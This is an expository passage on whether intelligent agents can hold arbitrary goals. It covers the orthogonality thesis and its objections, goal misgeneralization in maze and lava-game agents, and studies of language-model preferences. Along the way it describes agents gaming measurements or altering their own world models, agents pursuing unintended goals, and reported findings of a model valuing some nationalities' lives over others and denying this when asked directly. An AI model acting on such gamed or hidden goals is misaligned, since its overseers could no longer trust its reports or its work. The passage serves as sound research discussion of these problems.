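### From unlimited machines to possible ones

Armstrong begins with agents that have unlimited computing power. He points to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design, which Armstrong thought would work with any utility function. A commenter on the draft objected, and Armstrong accepted the correction. AIXI predicts its inputs by considering all the programs that might produce them, and these programs have no shared list of the things that exist. A designer can tell AIXI to maximise the number in its reward channel, or some other function of its inputs, but has no way to specify a goal such as "diamonds".

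*AIXI-tl*, a reduced version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, has the same limitation. Its owner could give it a high reward whenever a camera shows a diamond, but a good photograph of a diamond would produce the same reward.

The orthogonality thesis concerns the whole space of possible designs, and for each goal it requires only one design that can hold it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with AIXI-tl, which cannot hold some goals but is not a counterexample, because other designs could hold them.

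He adds that researchers have written down formulas for other unlimited agents, larger than their environments, that optimise any given goal. By early 2017, researchers had also described agents that can reason about themselves without losing their goals. These agents need computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider. The designer can give any of these agents any utility function. Anyone who thinks that all AIs must end up valuing sapient life would have to say that such designs can become efficient only if they have that goal, and no one has found a sign of this. But none of these designs is practical for any goal, so they are weak evidence about practical ones.

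Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds, so the claim that *some* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. He admits that this argument is very general. It is useful against someone who has only imagined human minds, but it can't show that a combination of properties is possible, because none of those minds could have properties that contradict each other.

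To argue from unlimited agents to real ones, Armstrong imagines a super-agent with unlimited resources and a goal G that has to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G effectively. If the super-agent can succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the super-agent isn't. Anyone who denies that the machine is possible must claim that the super-agent would fail, that a highly motivated human society would fail after a million years of trying, and that no course of training or evolution would ever produce the machine.

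Armstrong concedes that these further claims all follow from the first, that no efficient machine with goal G can exist. They show how much an opponent has to believe, but they are not separate evidence. The most persuasive item on his list concerns a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G. Such a society would itself be a kind of agent, so an opponent must say that it couldn't achieve G either, which is very hard to believe for a goal such as making paperclips.

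### Goals that people could build in

A machine may be possible in principle even if nobody can build it. Armstrong therefore argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with almost any goal. Some designs keep the utility function in a separate module, so a designer only has to replace that function to change the goal. For other designs, he starts from human goals, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He thinks that if anyone has ever had a goal, people could build an AI with the same goal.

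Armstrong then extends the range of goals that a highly intelligent agent could pursue. Someone with a gun to their head will walk a dog or fill in a form with great care, and the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. A designer could build the roles of the threatened person and the gunman into one machine. It would have a capable part whose goal is to survive, and a much simpler part that measures progress towards the designer's goal and erases the capable part if progress stops. Armstrong also describes an agent whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent, which may be long dead.

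The machine with the gun covers fewer goals than it seems to. Its simpler part can enforce only what it can measure, and the capable part will satisfy the measurement in whatever way takes the least effort. If the simple part counts paperclips with a camera, it has the same problem as the owner who wanted diamonds. Armstrong suggests that a capable part resembling a human would come to adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. This might happen, but it depends on the psychology of the machine.

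Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superhuman AI. *Incompleteness* means that there are goals that no superintelligence we build could have, and one such goal would be enough to establish it. *Convergence* means that every superintelligence we could build would have one of a small set of goals. People who expect clever machines to be moral need convergence to be true.

Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that intelligent machines would converge on similar goals, because they would have to do so even when their builders were trying to prevent it. A criminal who suspected that intelligent machines become honest would do everything he could to keep his own machine dishonest. Armstrong also questions why failed attempts to control a machine's goals would lead to only a narrow range of goals. Bugs and accidents could just as well produce a wider range.

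Another of his arguments uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that answers questions about the world accurately. If someone connected an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI could ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the best one for G. An opponent of the thesis must say that oracles are impossible, or that changing a machine's goal somehow removes its ability to predict. This is a good argument against convergence, but it gives weaker support to the no-extra-cost claim, because the human-level AI has to think of a plan before it can ask about it, and a single machine that was good at both planning and prediction might do better.

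A commenter on the draft described how agents might still converge on one goal. An agent may need "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confused problems that nobody can state formally, to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that ability may lead every agent that has it to decide that the same goal is right. Armstrong replied that nobody would find this plausible if "philosophical" were replaced with "mathematical", and asked what difference the word made. The commenter answered that people who improve their decision theories by reflection also tend to choose their goals by reflection, and that philosophers dislike anything arbitrary.

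Other commenters pointed out that avoiding arbitrary *beliefs* helps an agent achieve nearly any goal, whereas giving up an arbitrary *goal* doesn't help it achieve that goal. This seems the right reply for an agent with a definite goal, but it is less clear how it applies to people, who often start with only vague aims and use philosophy to decide what they want. If the commenter's guess were true, it would refute the possibility claim for machines above the threshold. Armstrong thought the guess was very unlikely to be true, but not impossible.

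He did not endorse the equal-likelihood claim. Toward the end of the paper, he says that the range of goals we should expect will narrow as people learn how AIs work and what their builders want. Shortly before the first such AI is built, it will probably be clear that the AI will have either the goals its designers intended or goals that result from one of a few specific mistakes. Until then, he thinks, we know so little that more or less any goal remains possible.

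### Paperclips with numbers on them

Under the no-extra-cost claim, some goals can still be much harder than others. Compare an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants only paperclips stamped with the factors of a certain 600-digit number, the product of two 300-digit primes. Both agents need wire and a machine to bend it, but the second also needs to find the primes. Trying every possible factor would take up to about 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Faster methods exist, but no published method would find the primes in a useful time on existing computers. *Factoring Is Hard* notes that the security of RSA, a common encryption method, depends on this difficulty. Its author also tried to factor a number that nobody had designed to be difficult. He quickly found 2, 3,851 and 4,332,967, but could not easily break up the large remainder.

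So the agent that wants stamped paperclips may be extremely intelligent and still never make one. This is consistent with the claim that wanting a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, because the paperclips would be just as hard to make for someone who had no interest in them but wanted to be paid for making them. A fast way to factor such numbers would help both the hired worker and the agent.

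Yudkowsky tests the claim by asking whether an agent that wanted some result for its own sake could achieve at least as much as a superintelligence that very rich aliens paid to produce it. The claim would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this failure made it worse at planning. The paid superintelligence would not have this failing, so it would make more paperclips.

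He thinks the agent would have no such weakness. It has to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce, and which plan would produce the most. These are questions of fact, and so are all the questions about physics and economics that they lead to. The agent doesn't have to be curious to study electromagnetism if it can see that this will be useful for making paperclips.

Yudkowsky excludes a few odd goals, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. An agent could not meet this goal just by producing paperclips, because the goal also concerns how the agent thinks.

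### Belief and value

In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *obliqueness thesis* as an alternative. According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that builds on her work, she denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which change as the agent becomes more intelligent, and values, which do not. She holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but does not lead all agents to the same values.

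One argument for the view that every goal is compatible with high intelligence is that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. Suppose two robots must each choose between the kettle and the hot tap.

| | Robot A: kettle works | Robot A: kettle broken | Robot B: kettle works | Robot B: kettle broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of using the kettle | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
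| Utility of using the tap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 |

For Robot A, the kettle has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the tap has 0.4. For Robot B, the kettle has 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and the tap has 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The robots have different beliefs and different values, but they rate both acts the same. In general, if P(*w*) is the probability of a state *w* and *U*(*a*, *w*) is the utility of act *a* in that state, then

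P(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*) = [*k*(*w*) × P(*w*)] × [*U*(*a*, *w*) ÷ *k*(*w*)]

so one can multiply the probabilities by any positive factors *k*(*w*) that keep their total at 1, and undo the effect by dividing the utilities. Intelligence clearly affects beliefs. If what we call a belief in one description of an agent is a value in another, the argument goes, then intelligence must affect values as well.

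But suppose both robots hear a click that is twice as likely if the kettle works as if it doesn't. Robot A's probability that it works rises to 2/3 and Robot B's rises to 8/9. The kettle is now worth 1.67 times as much as the tap to each of them, so they still choose alike. Their behaviour was already ambiguous before the click, and the click changed their probabilities but not their utilities, so neither robot's values changed.

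The duality is therefore better evidence that an observer can't infer values from behaviour than that intelligence changes values. Robot B values the same tepid cup at 0.25 on some days and 1 on others, so Savage's theory would exclude it. On the view that a goal is a description, the tables the robots store would also distinguish them. The possibility claim is unaffected, since a designer could build either robot.

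Other arguments for obliqueness are stronger objections to the claim that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no extra difficulty. An agent with little computing power can't keep its preferences consistent across millions of possibilities, while a very intelligent agent with inconsistent preferences would be easy to exploit, like the customer who keeps paying to swap pizzas. Certain kinds of goal therefore fit certain levels of intelligence better. Goals that use concepts an agent already has are also easier to add than goals that need new ones. And an agent that learns better physics may go through an ontological crisis. "Paperclip", a convenient term for a creature with desks and paper, may be awkward for a mind that describes the world in quite different terms. This argument, unlike Villarreal's, doesn't need a theory of signs.

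A supporter can answer that any agent clever enough to make paperclips for pay must have the concept of a paperclip. That is true, but if a paid agent invents a new material and doesn't know whether a clip made from it counts, it can ask the aliens who are paying it. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask and must decide for itself what its goal covers.

Yudkowsky counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve a goal in the outside world as part of the goal, so this difficulty is an extra one. If agents had special trouble continuing to pursue every goal except kindness to sapient life, or building successors that would, he would count that against the thesis. He also reports a doubt raised by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, though he says he may not be quoting him correctly. Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that powerful machines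 with limited computing power could keep only some goals stable when they reflect on themselves, perhaps goals about their own inputs, because a machine can check those when it retrains itself. If so, practical machines might have roughly the same limitation as AIXI-tl, and the excluded goals might include the ones that are good for people.

### Goals that include the agent

Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The objection from self-reference is that this seemingly small exception would cover almost every goal that anyone worries about. A machine that acts on the physical world is part of that world. A powerful machine is a very important part, and its world model has to include the machine itself. Any goal about the whole world is then partly a goal about the machine.

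In a more specific version of the objection, a machine wants paperclips and judges its success by its world model. Once it is clever enough, it could alter the model to show a universe full of paperclips. To go on making real ones, it must also care about keeping the model accurate. So it seems that no very intelligent agent can care about paperclips alone.

This confuses what a goal is about with what an agent needs in order to achieve it. The condition for satisfying the goal "as many paperclips as possible" involves the machine only as metal that could be made into paperclips. When the machine considers altering its model, it should use its current model to predict the result, which is a broken machine and few paperclips. So it will keep its model accurate as a means to making paperclips, just as it keeps its motors oiled. If the machine's goal is instead a high *count* in its model, it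 will alter the model and achieve that goal, but its designer will have failed to give it the goal of making paperclips.

Still, the self-reference objection holds for some goals. Suppose a machine wants the universe to contain no accurate model of anything. It needs an accurate model to pursue this goal, and that model is one of the things it wants to eliminate. It could build a simple device to destroy everything, including itself, at the end, so an intelligent agent could have this goal for a time. But it couldn't be intelligent in the state it wants. The objection thus limits the possibility claim for a small class of goals, most of which Armstrong had already excluded. It is also a warning to designers that some goals are easier to give to a machine by accident than others.

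### Goals that lose the competition

Another objection is that strange agents are possible but wouldn't last. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares a machine with an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a while but will fall at any slight disturbance and never right itself. The paper argues that a machine that makes paperclips is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, so machines that are simply good at existing will eventually replace it.

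*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops this using the ideas of the philosopher Nick Land. It grants that a brilliant machine that wants paperclips is possible, and does not expect intelligent machines to be nice. But it argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence itself will have an advantage. The machine that wants paperclips has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, resist every change to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that have no such burden.

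A small disadvantage can matter if competition goes on for long enough. Suppose that one machine grows by 10 per cent a year, and another uses a hundredth of its gains to make paperclips, so it grows by 9.9 per cent. After a thousand years, the first is about two and a half times as large as the second. After ten thousand years, it is nearly nine thousand times as large.

The usual reply is that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can put all its resources into science and growth while it has rivals, and start making paperclips once it has won. Until then, it would behave the same as a machine that valued growth for its own sake, so selection would not favour either one. But if the competition never ends, the machine never makes a paperclip, like the robot whose button is always worth more tomorrow. A final goal that the machine never acts on might also fade, since losing it would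 not change the machine's behaviour.

The essay's author thinks the most serious difficulty is that a machine might win quickly and then have no rivals. He or she answers that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for surprises, all of which take intelligence. But a machine can use intelligence for these things without valuing it above all else. The goal of becoming more intelligent also has a translation problem, because an agent that learns more may have to decide what counts as intelligence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that selection may not favour intelligence at all. Ants are extremely successful, and large numbers of simple machines that copy themselves quickly might beat a few clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment whenever we liked.

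People are the best available evidence that goals change as intelligence grows. The essay notes that an urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the early universe, and that some people ruin their lives over chess. But in these examples goals develop in many different directions, and a person who gives up everything for chess has not come to value intelligence in general.

The selection objection mainly concerns the equal-likelihood claim and is a good reason to reject it, because some goals will be more common than others if machines compete. The argument about keeping a concept intact also challenges the no-extra-cost claim and adds to the case for obliqueness. The possibility claim is unaffected, as the essay acknowledges. The essay also lists findings that would count against it, for instance that more capable models keep their exact training targets when their picture of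 the world changes greatly, or that in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that value intelligence.

### Goals that name something still to be found

Some goals refer to a property without specifying what it consists in. An eighteenth-century shipowner might have ordered two captains to keep their crews free of scurvy when none of the three knew what caused it. One captain might have aired the cabins and the other might have handed out vinegar. If they had learned enough, both would have handed out lemons. Their plans would have converged because there was a fact about scurvy to discover.

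People who make the discoverable-property objection think human values may be like this. Suppose someone tells an AI to make humanity as productive as possible in the long run. It might first consider forced labour. As it learned more about people, it might find that they produce more when they are free, and that nobody who gave such an order would have meant an economy that ignores what people want. On this account, the AI would keep its goal, and its intelligence would help it understand better what the goal requires. If so, designers might be able to leave more for the AI to work out.

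This is plausible for goals that name such a property. But an AI that wanted the crew to get scurvy would learn the same facts and throw the lemons overboard. Discovery makes agents agree about the facts of scurvy, but they may still disagree about whether to prevent it. The objection is compatible with the possibility claim and the no-extra-cost claim, but it does bear on equal likelihood. If most designers give their machines goals that name health or prosperity, the machines' plans may resemble each other more as they learn.

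The productivity example also relies on forced labour being less productive. If it turned out to produce more, an AI whose only goal was output would use it. To rule it out in that case, the order has to mean more than output, and someone has to have given the AI that meaning. If nothing fixed which property an order referred to, investigation can't settle it, as with the cell that was both third from the left and one short of the right end.

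Some philosophers would go further and say that moral goodness is a discoverable property, and that nobody can fully understand what is right without being moved to do it. Yudkowsky calls this *universalist moral internalism*, and agrees that the orthogonality thesis contradicts it. He asks us to imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but which can predict everything people will say and think about right and wrong. Even if a philosopher insists that this machine doesn't truly understand morality, or isn't truly intelligent, it will make just as many paperclips unless the missing understanding makes it worse at predicting or planning.

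## What trained agents do with goals about states they have never met

People who train a machine influence its goal by rewarding what it does, and they can reward only what actually happens. Suppose someone trains the kitchen robot in a house where the kettle always works. The toy kitchen has eight possible states, but the robot meets only the four in which the kettle works. Any goal that correctly sorts those four into successes and failures fits all the rewards. There are 16 such goals, because the other four states can be sorted in 2⁴ ways. One is for tea to be ready, and another is for tea to be ready *or* the kettle to be broken. The owner may see no difference between robots with these two goals until the kettle breaks, when a robot with the second goal will stop working.

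Longer training narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A million afternoons in the kitchen include at most a million of the roughly 10²⁸ possible histories. The learning program's design, rather than the rewards, then determines which of the remaining goals the agent learns, because the design makes some goals easier to learn than others.

### The cheese in the corner

The best-known demonstration uses a computer game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, normally at a random spot. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The agent still found its way around, but it headed for the upper right corner, even though it had been rewarded only for reaching the cheese. They call this *goal misgeneralization*,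 meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designer did not intend.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. The agent is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts, and it has 3.5 million of them. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five corner, so the agent's behaviour didn't show whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner. Moving the cheese tests this, but the result is less clear than it first seemed. In some new mazes the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese.

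So it is too simple to say that the agent had learned to want the corner. A supporter of the pattern view can say that it had two goals, and that the layout of the maze determined which one it pursued. That is reasonable for two goals. But if supporters added another goal to explain every surprising route, the theory would fit any behaviour.

A second version of the game replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line at a random place. The agent could no longer identify the goal by position, but colour and shape still went together, so it might have learned to look for yellow things or for lines. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an agent that prefers colour has misgeneralised only if its designer wanted a line. The training record does not show what the designer wanted. The study also had to distinguish an agent's preferences from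 its abilities. In its small mazes, an agent that moves at random usually bumps into one of the objects before time runs out, after 96 steps on average, while a trained agent takes about four. An observer who recorded only which object an agent reached would therefore find a "preference" even in an agent that moved at random.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within regions of different sizes at the corner, and agents were more likely to learn to go for the cheese when the region was larger. But a few unusual mazes may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the game so that the cheese is at a random place with probability α and otherwise in the corner. If α is 0.01, an agent that always runs to the corner still gets the cheese in at least 99 per cent of mazes, so its average reward is barely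 reduced. The paper's remedy uses *regret*, the difference between what the agent earned in a maze and what the best policy would have earned there. Running to the corner causes no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so a trainer who looks for mazes with high regret will find the ones that distinguish the two goals. This works only if the trainer can produce such test cases, which is easy in the maze game but harder for a goal about, say, a kitchen in the next century.

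### Subgoals that cannot be reached

The corner was a real place the agent could reach, but agents that plan by imagining future states can end up aiming at states that cannot occur. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied agents that contain a *generator*, a learned model that proposes future states, or sets of states, as *targets*. Some generators produce the next state, and others produce a subgoal many steps away. A generator is useful because it can propose states the agent has never met, but for the same reason it sometimes proposes states the agent can never reach. Zhao (2025) calls hallucination and creativity two sides of the same coin in his thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

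To study how trained agents handle goals about states they have never met, Zhao and colleagues built a game in which a hero crosses a field of lava to kill a monster. The hero must first collect a sword and a shield, and cannot drop either. The game ends if the hero steps in lava or approaches the monster without both items. The game's states fall into four classes, according to which items the hero holds, and the hero can move between classes only by gaining an item.

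A *permanently infeasible* target is one that can never occur in the game. The generator might propose a picture with no hero, or one where the hero stands in a spot surrounded by lava. A *temporarily infeasible* target is a real state that the hero cannot reach from his current one. Once he holds the sword, every state without it is temporarily infeasible, although he could have reached many of them before he picked it up. These targets are easy to overlook because the picture shows a valid state.

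Even a few infeasible targets can badly mislead a planner, because it chooses the option with the highest estimated value. Suppose killing the monster is worth 1, and each step multiplies the value by 0.95. A feasible route of 20 steps is worth about 0.36. If the generator proposes a target with the hero on the far side of the lava, and the planner estimates that he can get there in three steps and reach the monster in three more, it values this infeasible route at about 0.74 and chooses it. In the sword game, about 3 per cent of the generator's targets were permanently infeasible and about 5 per cent temporarily infeasible. If a planner compares a dozen targets and the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is infeasible.

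Zhao and colleagues did not try to cure the generator. They attached an *evaluator*, a separate small network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a target, so that the agent can reject hopeless ones. If *D*(*s*, *g*) is the number of steps from state *s* to target *g*, and *s*′ is the state one step later, the evaluator learns by the rule

*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s*′, *g*)

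where *D*(*s*′, *g*) is 0 if *s*′ meets the target and infinite if the game ends there without meeting it. For a target two steps away, the count starts from 0 on arrival and works back to 1 and then 2. For an impossible target there is no arrival, so every round of training pushes the estimate higher. Nobody has to label targets as possible or impossible. The evaluator in fact learns a probability for each number of steps up to 16. Adding up the first five probabilities, for example, gives the chance of arriving within five steps.

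The evaluator also needs examples of targets that the agent cannot reach. Agents of this type commonly learn by *hindsight relabelling*, in which the training program takes a recorded episode and treats some state in it as the target. This is an efficient way to learn about reachable targets, but an evaluator trained only on those may rate an impossible state as close by. Zhao and colleagues therefore added two other sources of examples. In one, the program pairs recorded states with the generator's current proposals, including impossible pictures. In the other, it pairs them with states from other episodes of the same task. If the hero took the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another, the program can pair "sword only" with "shield only", and the evaluator learns that neither leads to the other. In the standard mixture, half the examples came from relabelling within an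 episode, and a quarter came from each new source.

### What the evaluator changed

In the main experiments, agents trained on 50 fields of 12 × 12 squares for 1.5 million steps. They then faced new fields, some with more lava than the training fields, and started empty-handed at the edge furthest from the monster. Each experiment had 20 runs.

One agent, Skipper, treats its targets as points on a map and looks for the best route through them. With the evaluator, its estimates for both kinds of infeasible target became much more accurate, it set out for such targets significantly less often, and it won more often on the new fields. Another agent, LEAP, commits to a single sequence of subgoals, so one impossible subgoal ruins the whole plan. LEAP failed too often on the full-sized fields for the results to be interpreted, so Zhao and colleagues moved it to fields of 8 × 8 squares. There too,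 the evaluator reduced the number of impossible subgoals and improved performance. LEAP gained more in a simpler game where the hero starts with both items, so no target can be temporarily infeasible.

The evaluator also helped Dyna, an older method that practises on imagined next moments between real ones. Dyna did not learn from any imagined moment that the evaluator gave less than a 5 per cent chance of coming next. With this filter, its value estimates and its scores on the training fields both improved. Zhao and colleagues show the sizes of all these improvements in graphs and call them significant, but give no percentages.

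The researchers used small games because a program can calculate the true distance between any two states in them, which lets them check the evaluator's answers. They also fitted the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more modern agent, but lacked the computing power to obtain results. It is therefore unknown how much such an evaluator would help in an ordinary kitchen.

The method can also wrongly reject new goals, because until an agent first reaches a difficult but possible target, its experience of that target looks just like its experience of an impossible one. The evaluator may still judge correctly by analogy with targets it knows, but Zhao and colleagues list rejecting a possible target among the errors to avoid. An evaluator trained on every flying machine before 1900 would have had good reason to reject the aeroplane. The estimate also depends on the agent's present skill, so a target out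 of reach today may become reachable with more practice.

The evaluator would not have helped the agent in the cheese maze either, because the upper right corner was a feasible target. Zhao argues in the thesis that rejecting bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization, and this is true when the bad targets are infeasible.

Of the three views, the one that treats a goal as a description fits these agents best. Each target comes with a test that returns 1 for states that meet it and 0 for all others, and this test is a satisfaction condition. An agent can steer towards a state that no history contains because the description of that state exists now. The agents are also evidence against the stronger claim that every useful piece of learning changes a goal's meaning. When the evaluator learns that a target is out of reach, the agent's plans change, but the test for having reached the target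 stays the same. This does not show that a cat or a person works in the same way, since engineers designed these agents around a generator of targets.

### Language models choosing between futures

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from enormous amounts of text, and nobody builds a list of targets into it. It can discuss futures that have never happened as fluently as the past. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models have consistent preferences among those futures. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair many times in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice.

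They then fitted a utility function to the choices. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much the utility seems to fluctuate. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If a parrot has an average of 1.0, a kayak has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 73 per cent of the time. If no set of numbers predicts the choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

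The numbers predicted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, preferences went in a circle in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples, compared with 25 per cent for coin tosses. Larger models also came closer to rating a gamble at the average of its possible results, even when they had to work out the odds themselves, as with an election. In 20 small invented scenarios, they rated intermediate states roughly according to what those states would lead to. This stopped when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. Simple programs could also estimate the utilities from the larger models' internal activity, and these estimates were nearly as accurate as the fitted numbers.

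In one disturbing result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve, *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, to the utility the model assigned to saving *N* lives in each country, then found the numbers of lives at which the two countries' curves gave equal utility. If both countries have *a* = 1, a difference of only 2.3 in *b* produces a rate of ten to one. The model may deny that it prefers one country to another when asked directly.

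Mazeika and colleagues conclude that values have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. Their results make it hard to argue that the models' answers are random. They show that a model can compare descriptions of states it has never met, and that something inside it tracks the comparison. But a description is a goal only if the agent *uses* it, and the robot did not use the note taped to its back. The study tested use once, by asking models open questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, but the test did not require them to act on their answers.

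How researchers ask also affects how well a model's stated values appear to match its choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models endorse with the choices they make in described situations. When models could answer questions about their values by saying they were neutral or declining to answer, their remaining answers matched their forced choices much better. When they could also be neutral in the situations, they chose that option so often that the match fell to nearly zero or below. A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like a preference. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an earlier finding that whether models' values look consistent depends heavily on how researchers ask.

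One explanation for these results is that the models had no settled preference on many of these questions. This is simpler than supposing that a goal's meaning shifts with its surroundings, though the results could also be taken to support that view.

### Whether the preferences do anything

Asking models to choose in more realistic stories does not settle the matter. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that such scenarios are still hypothetical, since a model that says it would turn a runaway trolley does not actually turn one. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose.

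Models were more willing to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The gap between their favourite and least favourite types of question usually implied that they would choose the favourite about 97 per cent of the time. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues note that training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so these preferences are not an obvious product of the rewards. This is another case of underdetermination, because rewarding a model for sorting a list when asked doesn't settle which of two lists it will pick when given the choice.

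The model has to do the task it chooses, so its choice has a consequence that a merely stated preference lacks. But that consequence would matter little to a model that didn't care which task it did. The preferences also concern work the model is about to do, so they are little evidence of whether it would act to bring about a distant state of the world.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that more directly. They first ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. One prompt offered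 an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and an otherwise identical prompt offered one from the bottom third. Language models then compared the two texts without seeing the offer.

The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since urging them to make an effort produced the better text in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When the prize was something harmful, of a kind that developers train models to refuse, their text won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with text written for no stated cause.

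The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Someone who doubts that a competition will save lives has no reason to write a better essay for it, however much she cares about saving them. But the essays got worse when the cause was harmful, which shows that an imaginary sponsor can affect the work, so disbelief is at most part of the explanation. The simplest reading is that the ranking guides the model's answers about which outcome is better but has no detectable influence on how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman also discuss an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on performance, so a preference may influence one kind of behaviour and not another.

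*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) also found an incomplete match between models' answers and their actions. It uses the answers to predict what models will do in games with money, a partner and an environment to protect. It considers only the last round of each game, so that differences in how far ahead models plan cannot explain wrong predictions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. The consequences of the mismatch for the partner's money and the environment varied with the game and the model.

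These failures are a problem for two of the views. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, an observer would have to decide whether the models' answers or their essays reveal the goal, since both are behaviour and they show different patterns. If a goal is a description that an agent uses, the models have the descriptions and can rank them, but a high rank is poor evidence that a model will work to bring about the outcome.
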